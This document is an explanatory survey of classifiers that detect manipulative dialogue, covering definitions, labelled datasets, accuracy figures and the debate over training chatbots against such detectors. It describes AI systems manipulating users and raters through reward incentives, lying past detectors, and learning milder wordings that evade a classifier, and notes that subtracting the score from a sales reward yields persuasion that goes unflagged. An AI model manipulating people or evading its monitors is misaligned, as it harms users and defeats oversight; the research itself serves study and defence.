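# Manipulation Classifiers and Their Use as Training Targets

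## What manipulation classifiers are and how they can become training targets

A manipulation classifier is a model that predicts whether a message or dialogue is manipulative, and sometimes which tactic it uses. Researchers train these classifiers on conversations that people have labelled, mostly to warn people who are being manipulated or to keep chatbots from manipulating their users. But the classifier's output is a number, so anyone training a language model can use it as an optimization target, training the model to produce text that scores lower or higher.

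*You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, describes an exchange that a classifier could be asked to label. Janice has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father Mike wants her to save the money, but instead of arguing about money, he tells her all weekend that if she goes off to that dangerous country, "your mother and I will be sick with fear". Janice feels guilty and cancels. Given Mike's lines, a classifier might return "manipulative, 0.9", where 0.9 is its estimate of the probability that they are manipulative. A classifier that also names tactics would pick one from its taxonomy, a list of defined tactics. The nearest label might be "playing the victim role". The cue, or visible sign of the tactic, is Mike's guilt-tripping sentence.

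Barnhill compares this with a second case, in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should give the money back. She feels guilty and returns it. The cue is much the same in both cases, but Barnhill counts only the Brazil case as manipulation, because there Mike stirs up guilt that he himself thinks is excessive. Mike never states this belief, so a reader can only guess at it from the subject matter.

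### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation influences someone by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement or hiding its aim, rather than by giving them reasons to weigh. This definition has two parts because no single feature covers the familiar examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the proposed definitions. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice, and defining it as trickery leaves out peer pressure. Defining it as non-rational influence includes too much, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for an interview. Joel Rudinow proposed a two-part definition in 1978, deception or playing on a supposed weakness, and philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, unites the two parts. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no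 definition will work.

The neighbouring concepts are somewhat easier to distinguish. Rational persuasion offers reasons and leaves the person to judge them. Coercion leaves the person only one acceptable option. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that the victim's judgement still works, and that the coercer relies on it to select that option. Deception aims to create a false belief. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, since one can also manipulate with truths, for instance by telling a nervous traveller about recent plane crashes. Barnhill disagrees and excludes plain lying from manipulation. So whether labellers should mark a plain lie as manipulative depends on whose definition they were given.

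Barnhill's published definition of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, has two conditions. The influence must make someone fall short of "ideals for belief, desire, or emotion", and it must do so in ways that typically, or in the present context probably, do not serve that person's interest. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of labelled film dialogues, cites her work for a looser definition that has neither condition. It defines manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Read literally, this covers a job applicant who gives honest and excellent reasons for hiring her. It also misses one of Barnhill's own examples, a nurse who gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by flirting with him, because the patient is the one who benefits.

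Barnhill may not want the argument settled by definition. Wang and colleagues cite a chapter of hers for their wording. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary of that chapter in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, she suggests asking what concern people are expressing when they call an influence manipulative, and whether influence of that form is a problem. A list of named tactics is arguably closer to that advice than a yes-or-no label.

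### What a reader of the text can observe

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Most of what they describe is not recorded in the transcript.

A system has an incentive towards a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's decisions, what they affect, and the reward. If a path runs from decision to reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. A recommender that is rewarded for engagement over many sessions has such a path, because a more predictable user is easier to keep engaged. Finding the path requires knowing the training set-up, and an incentive alone does not show that the system acts on it.

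They say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They find no agreed way to measure this. One proposal counts an action as intended only if the system had alternatives and, according to its own world model, none of them would have done better. A language model's world model is not readily accessible. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) leaves intent out of its definition. It calls a message manipulative if the human's response benefits the agent and comes about because the message bypassed rational deliberation, induced a faulty mental state or put the human under pressure. Applying this definition doesn't require examining the system's internals, but it does require judging how the message affected the person's mind.

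Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The text of a message helps in judging this, because a reader can see whether it states an aim. But the text alone doesn't establish whether the stated aim is the real one (Mike talks about danger and means money) or what the listener noticed. Asking the listener whether they noticed is not fully reliable either, because the question itself can prompt a yes. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. Barnhill disagrees, because Janice may see exactly what her father is doing and still give in. A classifier that flags open guilt trips therefore follows Barnhill's view.

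To determine whether a system harmed someone, we have to judge whether they were, on balance, worse off than if it had not acted. The transcript usually ends too early to show this. The comparison also requires value judgements, because a news recommender that changes someone's beliefs may simply be informing them.

A text classifier detects cues and infers the rest, which can make it less accurate. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), taggers that label tactics in supportive rather than manipulative replies scored 0.94 on questioning and 0.87 on advice, both easy to spot from the wording, but 0.59 on reappraisal, where the label depends more on what the sentence is meant to do. The problem looks worse for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that shows users a chatbot's tactics, and took the labels from the chatbot's own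 plan because the independent classifier it tried barely beat chance.

### How researchers report accuracy

In an early study, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, 583 dialogues. Human labellers had judged 399 of them manipulative and 184 not. The model flagged 345 as manipulative.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are manipulative: 272 of 345, or 0.79.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of manipulative texts that the classifier flags: 272 of 399, or 0.68.
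- The false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that it wrongly flags: 73 of 184, or 0.40.
- Kappa is agreement corrected for chance: the model matched the human labels on 65.7% of dialogues, random labelling at the same rates would match on 53.4%, and so kappa is (0.657 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534), or about 0.26.

Precision depends heavily on how common manipulation is. More than two thirds of these dialogues were manipulative, a far higher share than in ordinary conversation. If 1 message in 100 were manipulative and the classifier's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, it would correctly flag 68 messages out of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 3,900. Precision would fall from 0.79 to under 0.02.

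Kappa measures how much labellers agree, not whether they are correct. The three people who labelled each *MentalManip* dialogue reached a kappa of 0.596, which is moderate. Two language models reached 0.94 when they labelled scammers' tactics in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a collection of scam calls. The score may be higher because tactics in scam calls are easier to name, but two models that learned from similar text may also make the same mistakes, which kappa would count as agreement.

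### One classifier, five uses

The same classifier can be used for several purposes, which differ in how strongly they select for behaviour it misjudges. Selection is weakest when a developer uses the classifier only for measurement, running it over a finished model's conversations and reporting how often it flags them, without using the score in training. There is still some selection if the developer builds many versions and ships whichever scores best. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar worry about recommender systems, where repeated rounds of retraining and tuning may favour manipulative strategies that nobody set out to train.

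The next use is to warn users. The chatbot is still not trained on the score, but a human scammer who can see which lines set off the warning can rewrite them.

Filtering means removing flagged conversations from the data a model is trained on. With the error rates above, a filter would discard 40% of the innocent dialogues and keep 32% of the manipulative ones, which would be the kind the classifier misses. Carroll and colleagues expect filtering to be difficult because manipulation can be subtle. But the filter acts once, on text that already exists, so no new text is produced in response to it.

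That changes when the score enters the reward. The usual form is a penalised objective:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the model's response, R is the task reward, C is the classifier's score between 0 and 1, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the penalty. Training makes responses with a high R′ more likely.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to talk customers out of cancelling a subscription, and the task reward is the share of customers who stay. With λ at 0.5, three possible replies might come out like this (the figures are invented):

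| Reply | Task reward | Classifier score | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt guilt trip | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Honest summary of what the plan offers | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Guilt trip in milder words | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The penalty moves the blunt guilt trip below the honest reply. The mild guilt trip ranks first, and no choice of λ would put the honest reply ahead of it, because the classifier gives both the same score. A heavier penalty helps only where the classifier scores the honest reply lower than the manipulative one. In this example, the average classifier score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but customers still stay because they feel guilty.

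This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The classifier's score is a proxy for manipulation, and it was informative as long as nobody was choosing words to lower it.

This failure occurs only if manipulation raises the task reward and training comes across wordings that the classifier misses. The first condition is fairly common. A chatbot's task reward is often the score its responses get from a reward model, which learns from human ratings how to score them. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained this way probably have an incentive to win the raters' approval by any means available, including an authoritative tone. Kenton and colleagues had earlier considered having the raters penalize manipulative language, but noted that a rater may fall for the manipulation. They suggested having a separate person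 judge the conversation from outside, a role that a classifier can fill more cheaply.

The second condition depends on how training proceeds. In on-policy training, the model writes its own responses, is scored on them, and becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. Training can therefore reinforce a wording that the classifier misses, even if the model produces that wording only occasionally. The training experiments test whether this happens in practice.

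Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. This discourages gibberish that happens to get a low classifier score. But the penalty does not distinguish between becoming more honest and evading the classifier, and it may even favour evasion if changing a few phrases is a smaller departure than giving up the manipulative tactic. Because the model may have learned to evade the classifier used in training, a low score from that classifier is weak evidence that the finished model is not manipulative. A held-out classifier, one not used in training, provides a better check, but still a weak one if both classifiers learned from the same labels.

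The last use adds the classifier's score to the reward instead of subtracting it, which trains a model to write manipulative text. Wang and colleagues warn that their data could help someone build a scam chatbot. Goodhart's law applies here too, since such a model may produce many guilt trips and threats that score highly but persuade nobody. Someone who wants to influence people would probably do better to subtract the score from a task reward based on sales or belief shift (the change in a person's stated belief between the start and end of a conversation). Training then favours text that persuades without being flagged. The subscription company in the example used this objective, and the formula is the same whether the company wanted to protect its customers or avoid getting caught.

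## How manipulative dialogue is labelled and how well models recognize it

Most research on recognizing manipulation in conversation builds on *MentalManip*, a set of film dialogues that Wang and colleagues labelled in 2024. Later datasets borrow its definition, its list of tactics or its search phrases, so its design choices still affect what classifiers learn.

### From film scripts to labels

Wang and colleagues started with a public corpus of 220,579 conversational exchanges from 617 film scripts. They kept only dialogues between two characters and replaced the names with "Person1" and "Person2". Manipulation is fairly rare even in films, so labelling a random sample would have wasted most of the labellers' time. The researchers instead used two methods to find dialogues likely to contain manipulation.

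One method of finding candidate dialogues was a phrase search. The researchers googled queries such as "phrases manipulative people use" and reduced the results to 175 key phrases, including "you are too sensitive", "know your place" and "I do not remember". A dialogue became a candidate if one of its sentences contained enough of a phrase's words. The threshold was 100% for phrases of up to four words and 70% for phrases of more than ten. This produced 1,406 dialogues.

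The other search used language models. GPT-4 Turbo went through the whole corpus and flagged dialogues, but when Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 of these, they agreed with the flag on only 464, about a third. They used the checked dialogues to train BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, to tell manipulation from general rudeness and abuse. They then ran BERT over everything GPT-4 Turbo had flagged and kept 3,739 dialogues. After they removed duplicates and broken fragments from both searches, 4,876 candidates remained.

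Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, with three students assigned to each one. Each student decided whether the dialogue contained manipulation. If it did, the student chose up to three techniques, said whether there was a victim, chose up to two vulnerabilities that the manipulator was targeting, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The five possible vulnerabilities were naivety, dependency, low self-esteem, over-responsibility (being too ready to blame oneself) and over-intellectualization (assuming that hurtful behaviour must have a good reason). In one dialogue, Person2 is scared and Person1 insists that there is nothing to worry about. One student labelled it manipulative, with "persuasion or seduction" as the technique, naivety as the vulnerability, and a confidence of 4.

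The table lists the 11 techniques. The shares come from *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which counted the technique labels in the dialogues on which all three students had agreed.

| Technique | What the manipulator does | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or seduction | Uses charm, emotional appeal or logical reasoning to lower someone's defences | 26% |
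| Shaming or belittlement | Uses sarcasm, criticism and put-downs to make someone feel inferior | 16% |
| Accusation | Suggests that the victim is at fault, selfish or uncaring | 15% |
| Intimidation | Puts someone on the defensive with veiled threats | 14% |
| Rationalization | Makes excuses for bad behaviour | 9% |
| Brandishing anger | Shocks someone into submission with a show of anger | 6% |
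| Denial | Denies wrongdoing or pretends not to understand the complaint | 4% |
| Evasion | Ignores the matter or answers vaguely | 4% |
| Playing the victim role | Poses as a victim to win sympathy or divert attention | 3% |
| Feigning innocence | Implies that any harm was accidental | 2% |
| Playing the servant role | Presents a selfish aim as service to a nobler cause | 1% |

The most common technique also has the loosest definition, which covers using logical reasoning to overcome someone's doubts. People normally call that persuasion, so a labeller who applies the definition literally could mark an honest argument as manipulative.

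A quality review left 4,000 dialogues, on which agreement between annotators was moderate (kappa = 0.596). Wang and colleagues released two versions of the labels. The unanimous version contains the 2,915 dialogues on which all three students gave the same yes-or-no answer, 2,016 of them manipulative and 899 innocent. The majority version contains all 4,000, with 2,818 manipulative and 1,182 innocent. In both versions, a technique or vulnerability counts only if at least two students chose it. In the unanimous version, 87% of the manipulative dialogues have a technique label but only 30% have a vulnerability label. Vulnerabilities are probably harder to identify because they belong to the other person, who may hardly speak, while techniques show in the manipulator's words.

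### What the search leaves out

The students saw a dialogue only if it contained a listed phrase or GPT-4 Turbo had flagged it. *MentalManip* therefore has no examples, in either its training or its test dialogues, of manipulation that avoids the listed phrases and that GPT-4 Turbo missed. A classifier's recall on this dataset measures how much it detects of the manipulation that the phrase list or GPT-4 Turbo could already find. Its recall on all manipulation could be much lower.

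Mike's line about being sick with fear if his daughter goes to Brazil matches none of the 14 phrases that Wang and colleagues print as examples. Unless it matches one of the other 161, the line would have entered the dataset only if GPT-4 Turbo had flagged it.

Several of the phrases come from self-help pages about controlling partners and people who play the victim, so they probably suit a couple's quarrel better than a sales call or a chatbot urging a subscriber not to cancel.

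The innocent dialogues were also selected by the search: a phrase list or a model picked them out as suspicious, and the students then judged them not manipulative. Because they too contain phrases like "you are too sensitive", a classifier can't do well just by spotting such phrases. But this selection also means that GPT-4 Turbo's false positive rate of 0.40 probably overstates how often it would flag everyday conversation. Measuring the difference would require labelling a random sample.

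### The first results

Wang and colleagues first tested whether models flag too many dialogues as manipulative by giving three models the 899 innocent dialogues from the unanimous version. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of them, or 35%. The smaller version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, flagged 895, and the larger version flagged 879. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation.

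The main test used 583 held-out dialogues, a fifth of those with unanimous labels. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 65.7% of them when given no examples and on 72.4% when the prompt included three labelled examples. Manipulative dialogues outnumber innocent ones by 2.24 to 1, so a program that always answered "manipulative" would be right on about 69%.

The best result came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on the *MentalManip* training dialogues, reached 76.8% accuracy. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, reached 76.6% with the same training, so model size made little difference. Training data mattered more. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on seven existing datasets about subjects such as hate speech, stress and depression, and the best of these runs reached only 72.7%.

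Naming the technique was much harder for models than spotting manipulation. The prompt stated that the dialogue was manipulative and defined all 11 techniques. GPT-4 Turbo still reached only 11% accuracy, or 22% with two examples, and the best fine-tuned model reached 26%. An answer presumably counted as correct only if it named exactly the techniques the students agreed on, which is a strict test.

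The scores for single techniques are more informative. GPT-4 Turbo found 88% of the dialogues labelled "playing the victim role", the tactic nearest to Mike's, but its precision was under 6%, meaning the students had not chosen that label in about 17 of every 18 dialogues where the model did. It was usually right when it named "persuasion or seduction", but it missed 60% of the cases. An app that used this model to name the tactic behind each warning would often have given the wrong explanation.

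### Better prompts

Several groups tried to improve on these results by changing the instructions, without any training. *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* had the model work out what each speaker intends before judging the dialogue. This seems sensible, since manipulation differs from persuasion largely in the speaker's aim. Chen and colleagues report that the method reached 72.6% accuracy with a version of GPT-4, compared with the 72.4% that Wang and colleagues had already reached by adding three examples.

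Intent-aware prompting did worse on small models. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three, and accuracy on *MentalManip* fell each time. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a Microsoft model, recall dropped from 94% to 73% while precision rose from 72% to 77%. Much of the effect, then, was to make the model less likely to label a dialogue manipulative. That can help or hurt, depending on how readily the model flags dialogues without the prompt. The prompt also can't supply evidence of intent that the dialogue lacks.

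*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-stage prompt. The model first lists what each person says and does, paying attention to mismatches between the two. It then infers their attitudes from the list and decides which manipulation techniques, if any, they are using. The name refers to self-perception theory in psychology, which holds that people infer their own attitudes by observing how they behave.

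Khanna and colleagues built *MultiManip*, a test set of 220 multi-person dialogues from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, where contestants have good reason to manipulate each other. About half the dialogues are manipulative. Llama-3.1-70B selected the candidates, so the set again probably lacks manipulation that a language model fails to detect. Five students labelled each dialogue with *MentalManip*'s techniques.

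On *MultiManip*, the two-stage prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy at naming techniques from 0.27 to 0.42. But a prompt with a few examples reached 0.39, and the difference between 0.39 and 0.42 is about seven answers across 220 dialogues, which could easily be chance. Khanna and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.37 with a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.20. This is impossible if all three are averaged in the same way, because F1 combines precision and recall and can't exceed both.

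The gain was larger on *MentalManip*'s own dialogues, where GPT-4o's score rose from 0.11 to 0.45, compared with 0.35 when the prompt simply had it reason step by step. Structured prompts seem to help models name techniques, but a model that gets fewer than half right is still unreliable for this task.

### Better training and more natural dialogue

Gao and colleagues returned to fine-tuning. Their method, called MentalMAC in an early version and MentalMAD in a later one, uses a large "teacher" model, LLaMA3-70B, to generate training data for small "student" models. The teacher creates extra dialogues by recombining pairs that have the same label. It also writes correct explanations of the labels, deliberately wrong explanations, and feedback on the wrong ones.

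Training includes wrong explanations because non-manipulative dialogues are hard to learn from. The teacher can point to the line that makes a dialogue manipulative, but for a non-manipulative dialogue it can only list what is absent. A critique of an explanation that wrongly calls the dialogue manipulative gives the student something more specific to learn. Training starts with all the tasks together, then drops the feedback task, and ends with only yes-or-no answers.

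The invented dialogues are a possible weak point, because each takes its label from its parent dialogues and nobody checks it. When three people reviewed a sample of 200, at least two accepted the label in 186 cases. Of the other 14 dialogues, 11 were labelled innocent. The teacher was apparently worse at writing innocent conversations that look suspicious than at writing manipulative ones.

Gao and colleagues also built *ReaMent*, a set of 5,000 dialogues from automatic transcripts of unscripted web videos, including interviews, group discussions and outdoor activities. They sampled 102,000 dialogues at random and used LLaMA3-70B and *MentalManip*'s key phrases to pick out candidates. They then added some randomly chosen dialogues that neither method had flagged, so the set can include manipulation that both missed. However, 68% of the finished set is manipulative, so it is no better than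 *MentalManip* for estimating how a classifier would perform where manipulation is rare.

The next table compares models on the unanimous *MentalManip* dialogues. The false positive rates and kappas are calculated from the published precision, recall and class counts. Wang and colleagues tested the GPT-4 Turbo and Llama models, while Gao and colleagues tested the others on a separate random split, so small differences mean little.

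| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Kappa with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "manipulative" | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Chat, no examples | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
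| MiniCPM3-4B, trained with MentalMAD | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The best accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.79, but kappa did not improve, because the newer model, MiniCPM3-4B, catches more manipulation but also wrongly flags more non-manipulative dialogues. It does require less computation, since it has less than a third as many parameters as Llama-2-13B.

More surprisingly, GPT-5 Chat, a far more capable model than GPT-4 Turbo, wrongly flagged 80% of the innocent dialogues, twice GPT-4 Turbo's rate. It also agreed with the labels less after correcting for chance. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, behaved similarly. These two models date from 2025, and the stronger models released since then may do better, but the results give little reason to expect general capability alone to solve the problem.

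One explanation is that newer models apply a broader concept of manipulation than the students did. The definition behind the labels is broad enough to justify flagging many of these near misses, and a model given no examples cannot learn where the students set the threshold. Fine-tuning teaches the model that threshold, which makes it more accurate on this dataset, but part of what it learns is the standard of one group of labellers.

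The gap between prompted and fine-tuned models is similar on *ReaMent*. Always answering "manipulative" would score about 70% on its test dialogues, and GPT-5 Chat scored 70.9%. After MentalMAD training, Phi-3.5-Mini scored 81.2% and wrongly flagged 23% of the non-manipulative dialogues, compared with roughly 85% for GPT-5 Chat. Its kappa works out at 0.57, the best result on either dataset, even though *ReaMent* has the more natural conversations.

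GPT-5 Chat made the opposite error on *LegalCon*, a set of 1,038 courtroom exchanges. It wrongly flagged only about 5% of the innocent exchanges but caught just 46% of the manipulative ones. A developer who chose a cut-off for family quarrels could therefore miss most of the manipulation in more formal settings. Fine-tuning helped here too, with MiniCPM3-4B reaching 91.3%. But Gao and colleagues trained the model on each dataset before testing it there, so the result doesn't show how a classifier would do in a setting it had not been trained for.

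### Manipulation in speech

Speech from a phone scammer or a voice assistant carries tone and timing as well as words. To test whether models can use these cues, Chen and colleagues turned dialogues from *MentalManip* into audio with six synthetic voices, giving each speaker a fixed voice. They showed Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio, four labelled examples, then played it 250 manipulative and 90 non-manipulative clips. The model judged each clip five times, and they used the majority answer.

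The model caught 34.8% of the manipulative clips and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the innocent ones. It labelled 79% of the manipulative clips it caught as either intimidation or persuasion and seduction, and none as rationalization or denial, which depend on what a sentence means. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was reacting to a stern or warm voice.

This is weak evidence that speech itself is the obstacle. Chen and colleagues did not test the same model on the written dialogues, and a model that small might have missed much of the manipulation in text too. They also used synthetic voices without instructing them to sound manipulative. The results also depend heavily on the choice of model. In early trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and another audio model flagged so many innocent clips, often because a voice sounded agitated, that Chen and colleagues left both out.

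### Errors that better models can fix, and disagreement that they can't

Some of these errors clearly come from the models. A classifier that mistakes swearing for manipulation, or detects manipulation only in stern voices, relies on the wrong cues. One that labels nearly everything manipulative has its threshold set too low. The students judged that many of the dialogues such models flag were not manipulative, and training on the students' labels reduces false positives.

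The three students who labelled each *MentalManip* dialogue all agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues and split two to one on the other 1,085, so two students labelling the same dialogue gave the same answer about 82% of the time. For *ReaMent*, where the labels were unanimous on 3,355 of 5,000 dialogues, the figure is 78%. On a split dialogue, a classifier contradicts at least one labeller whatever it answers.

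Published accuracy figures mostly leave this problem out, although a classifier in actual use has to handle contested conversations too. Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested their models only on unanimous dialogues, presumably the clearer cases. Wang and colleagues also reported results for the majority version. The fine-tuned Llama-2-13B was 74.8% accurate there, down from 76.8% on the unanimous version, even though always answering "manipulative" scores slightly higher on the majority version than on the unanimous one, at about 70%.

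Even the unanimous labels are less reliable than the agreement suggests. Chen and colleagues gave eight new student volunteers 100 of these dialogues, 50 labelled manipulative and 50 labelled innocent. When the volunteers read the text, their majority verdict matched the original label on 72 dialogues. They judged 19 of the manipulative dialogues innocent and 9 of the innocent ones manipulative. When they listened to the audio, they matched the original label on 56, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance.

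The 72% corresponds to a kappa of 0.44, while the best fine-tuned models have a kappa of 0.46 with the same kind of labels. This suggests that a trained classifier reproduces the original labels about as well as a new group of people does. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found something similar when coding chat messages for signs such as suicidal thoughts. Human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.613, and a language model agreed with their majority at 0.566.

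Chen and colleagues' check was small, though, and some of the volunteers agreed poorly with one another. Trained people can do better. Before labelling *ReaMent*, Gao and colleagues trained their applicants and tested them on 100 *MentalManip* dialogues whose labels had been unanimous. The 12 they kept each matched at least 85% of the labels. The best classifier matches 79%, so it can probably improve somewhat. But the test selected people who already judged as the first students had, so the two datasets are not independent evidence about what people in general consider manipulative.

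Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. If it were, the more confident students would probably agree more with the others, but Wang and colleagues found no such relationship. They noticed that some students set a higher bar for manipulation than others. In some dialogues both characters were manipulating each other, which made it hard to say who the victim was. Some students also recognized the film and knew more about the characters than the lines revealed.

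Tiredness played a part, as students reported seeing manipulation everywhere after long sessions. Khanna and colleagues advised their labellers to do no more than 20 dialogues a day, trained them with worked examples and gave them a reference manual. Agreement between the labellers was still only 0.429 (kappa), lower than for *MentalManip*, perhaps because schemes among several contestants are harder to follow. The labellers found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to identify and had more trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. To judge whether a denial is manipulative, a labeller has to know whether the person did what they deny.

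Labellers agree much more when the question is narrower or when they have more to go on:

- *DECOR* (2026) covers deception by a language model. Two experts labelled 600 scenarios and reached a kappa of 0.87 on the model's written reasoning and 0.84 on its responses. They could read the reasoning as well as the response, so they had less need to guess at the aim. Agreement still fell to 0.55 for responses about education.
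- *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) looks for specific cognitive biases that covert chatbots exploited in comments during a discontinued field experiment. Two raters reached 0.835. The researchers had revised their definitions using the same comments on which they measured accuracy, and they warn that the labelling model would probably do less well on new ones.
- *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) deals with how people distort or withhold information in conversation. A set of cooperating language models wrote the labels, and they agreed with human labels at 0.82 on a sample of 100.

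None of these studies asks people to decide whether an influence is manipulative overall. Replacing that question with several narrower ones would probably make the labels more consistent, but could miss manipulation that fits none of them. Some subjectivity would still remain. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' own behaviour, covers 15 separate manipulation strategies and uses an AI judge, yet it acknowledges that assessing covert strategies requires some interpretation.

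Developers could also keep annotators' disagreement in the data instead of resolving it by majority vote. Chen and colleagues propose models that account for subjectivity. A simple version would train on the individual votes and predict what share of people would call a dialogue manipulative. At present, a score of 0.6 could mean that the classifier has low confidence about a clear case, or that it has correctly identified a case that divides people. More training might resolve the first problem, but the second requires someone to decide how many people must object before a reply counts as manipulative.

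## Four views on how manipulation classifiers should be used

Trained classifiers match the labels about as well as a new group of readers does. That makes them useful, but they make errors often enough that people disagree about how to use them. Some researchers want to train chatbots against them, while others would use them only to test finished models. Others would limit who gets the labelled data, and some would rather study the people exposed to manipulation.

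Much of this argument was developed for other detectors, which analyze a model's written reasoning or internal activity instead of its finished reply, so only parts of it apply to manipulation classifiers. Taken literally, the best-known rule in the debate doesn't forbid training on a manipulation classifier.

### Train on them

The case for training starts with the approval, clicks or viewing time that developers already train systems to win. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system can increase all of these by manipulating people. Their example is a recommender that draws users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. Language models also learn manipulation by imitating human text. But Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, and they think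 changing those incentives could keep a system from settling on manipulative behavior.

If they are right, keeping the classifier out of training lets training continue to reward manipulation. The subscription chatbot is still rewarded more for a guilt trip than for an honest summary, and each round of training strengthens whatever stops customers from leaving. A test at the end may reveal the problem, but the developer then has to fix it, and most fixes involve training against some measure of manipulation, which a classifier at least makes explicit.

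Human ratings alone may not be enough, because the manipulation may also work on the raters. In 2021, one of the two dangers that most concerned Kenton and colleagues was a model that manipulates people into giving it better feedback. Ratings offer no protection against this, because more effective manipulation earns the model higher scores. For example, a customer who feels guilty about cancelling may well rate the chatbot as caring.

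The outside rater they suggested would be in roughly the position of the students who labelled the film dialogues. Using such a rater should help with guilt and flattery, which work mainly on the person they are aimed at. It should help less with misleading arguments, which can fool the rater too. A fooled rater would label the argument as not manipulative, and the classifier would learn to pass others like it.

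The most developed proposal for training on a detector comes from Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and it concerns lies rather than manipulation. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI describes how it works. Developers train a lie detector on a model's internal activity, using a small number of answers that they know to be true or false. The detector then flags lies for the people who rate the model's answers, and the raters mark down lies that they would otherwise have preferred. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that this doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because a lie that gets past the detector still earns the best rating. Their experiments produced mostly honest models under some settings and models that lied undetected under others, and they recommend three conditions:

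- The detector should catch more than 90% of lies. Few undetected lies then remain in the data, so the model has little from which to learn what gets through.
- Training should be off-policy, meaning that the model learns from a fixed set of responses. It can't try out new wordings during training and keep the ones that evade the detector.
- A KL penalty of some strength should hold the model close to an honest original.

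Manipulation classifiers could be used in off-policy training, as lie detectors can. The other two conditions are harder to meet. The classifiers that catch at least 90% of the manipulative dialogues in *MentalManip* also flag nearly half or more of the non-manipulative ones. A chatbot trained against one of them would probably learn to avoid much harmless frankness and emotion along with the manipulation.

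Cundy and Gleave also had less ambiguous labels, because each lie in their data contradicts facts supplied with the conversation. Their KL penalty relies on the starting model being honest. If a language model has already learned to manipulate by imitating people, the penalty would partly preserve that behavior.

FAR.AI is cautious even about lie detectors. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, it suggests that developers could use them to build better-behaved models if the detectors remained reliable under training pressure, but adds that "the research is not there yet".

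The other protective use of the labels is to warn people, which requires no chatbot training. Researchers who build the datasets mostly aim to protect people, and a phone app that points out false urgency in a caller's words would do so directly. False alarms also do less damage here than in training, where a chatbot adjusts to every wrong flag. A person who knows the caller can dismiss a mistaken warning, though too many mistakes will teach them to dismiss every warning.

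### Test with them, but never train on them

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz set out the best-known rule against training on detectors in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes it. The rule applies when an AI produces an output X by some method M, and researchers analyse M with a technique T. Developers may train on X, but never on M or T, because they use T to detect misbehaviour. If they train on T, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer see how the model works where they most need to.

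Byrnes also quotes a 2022 version of this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

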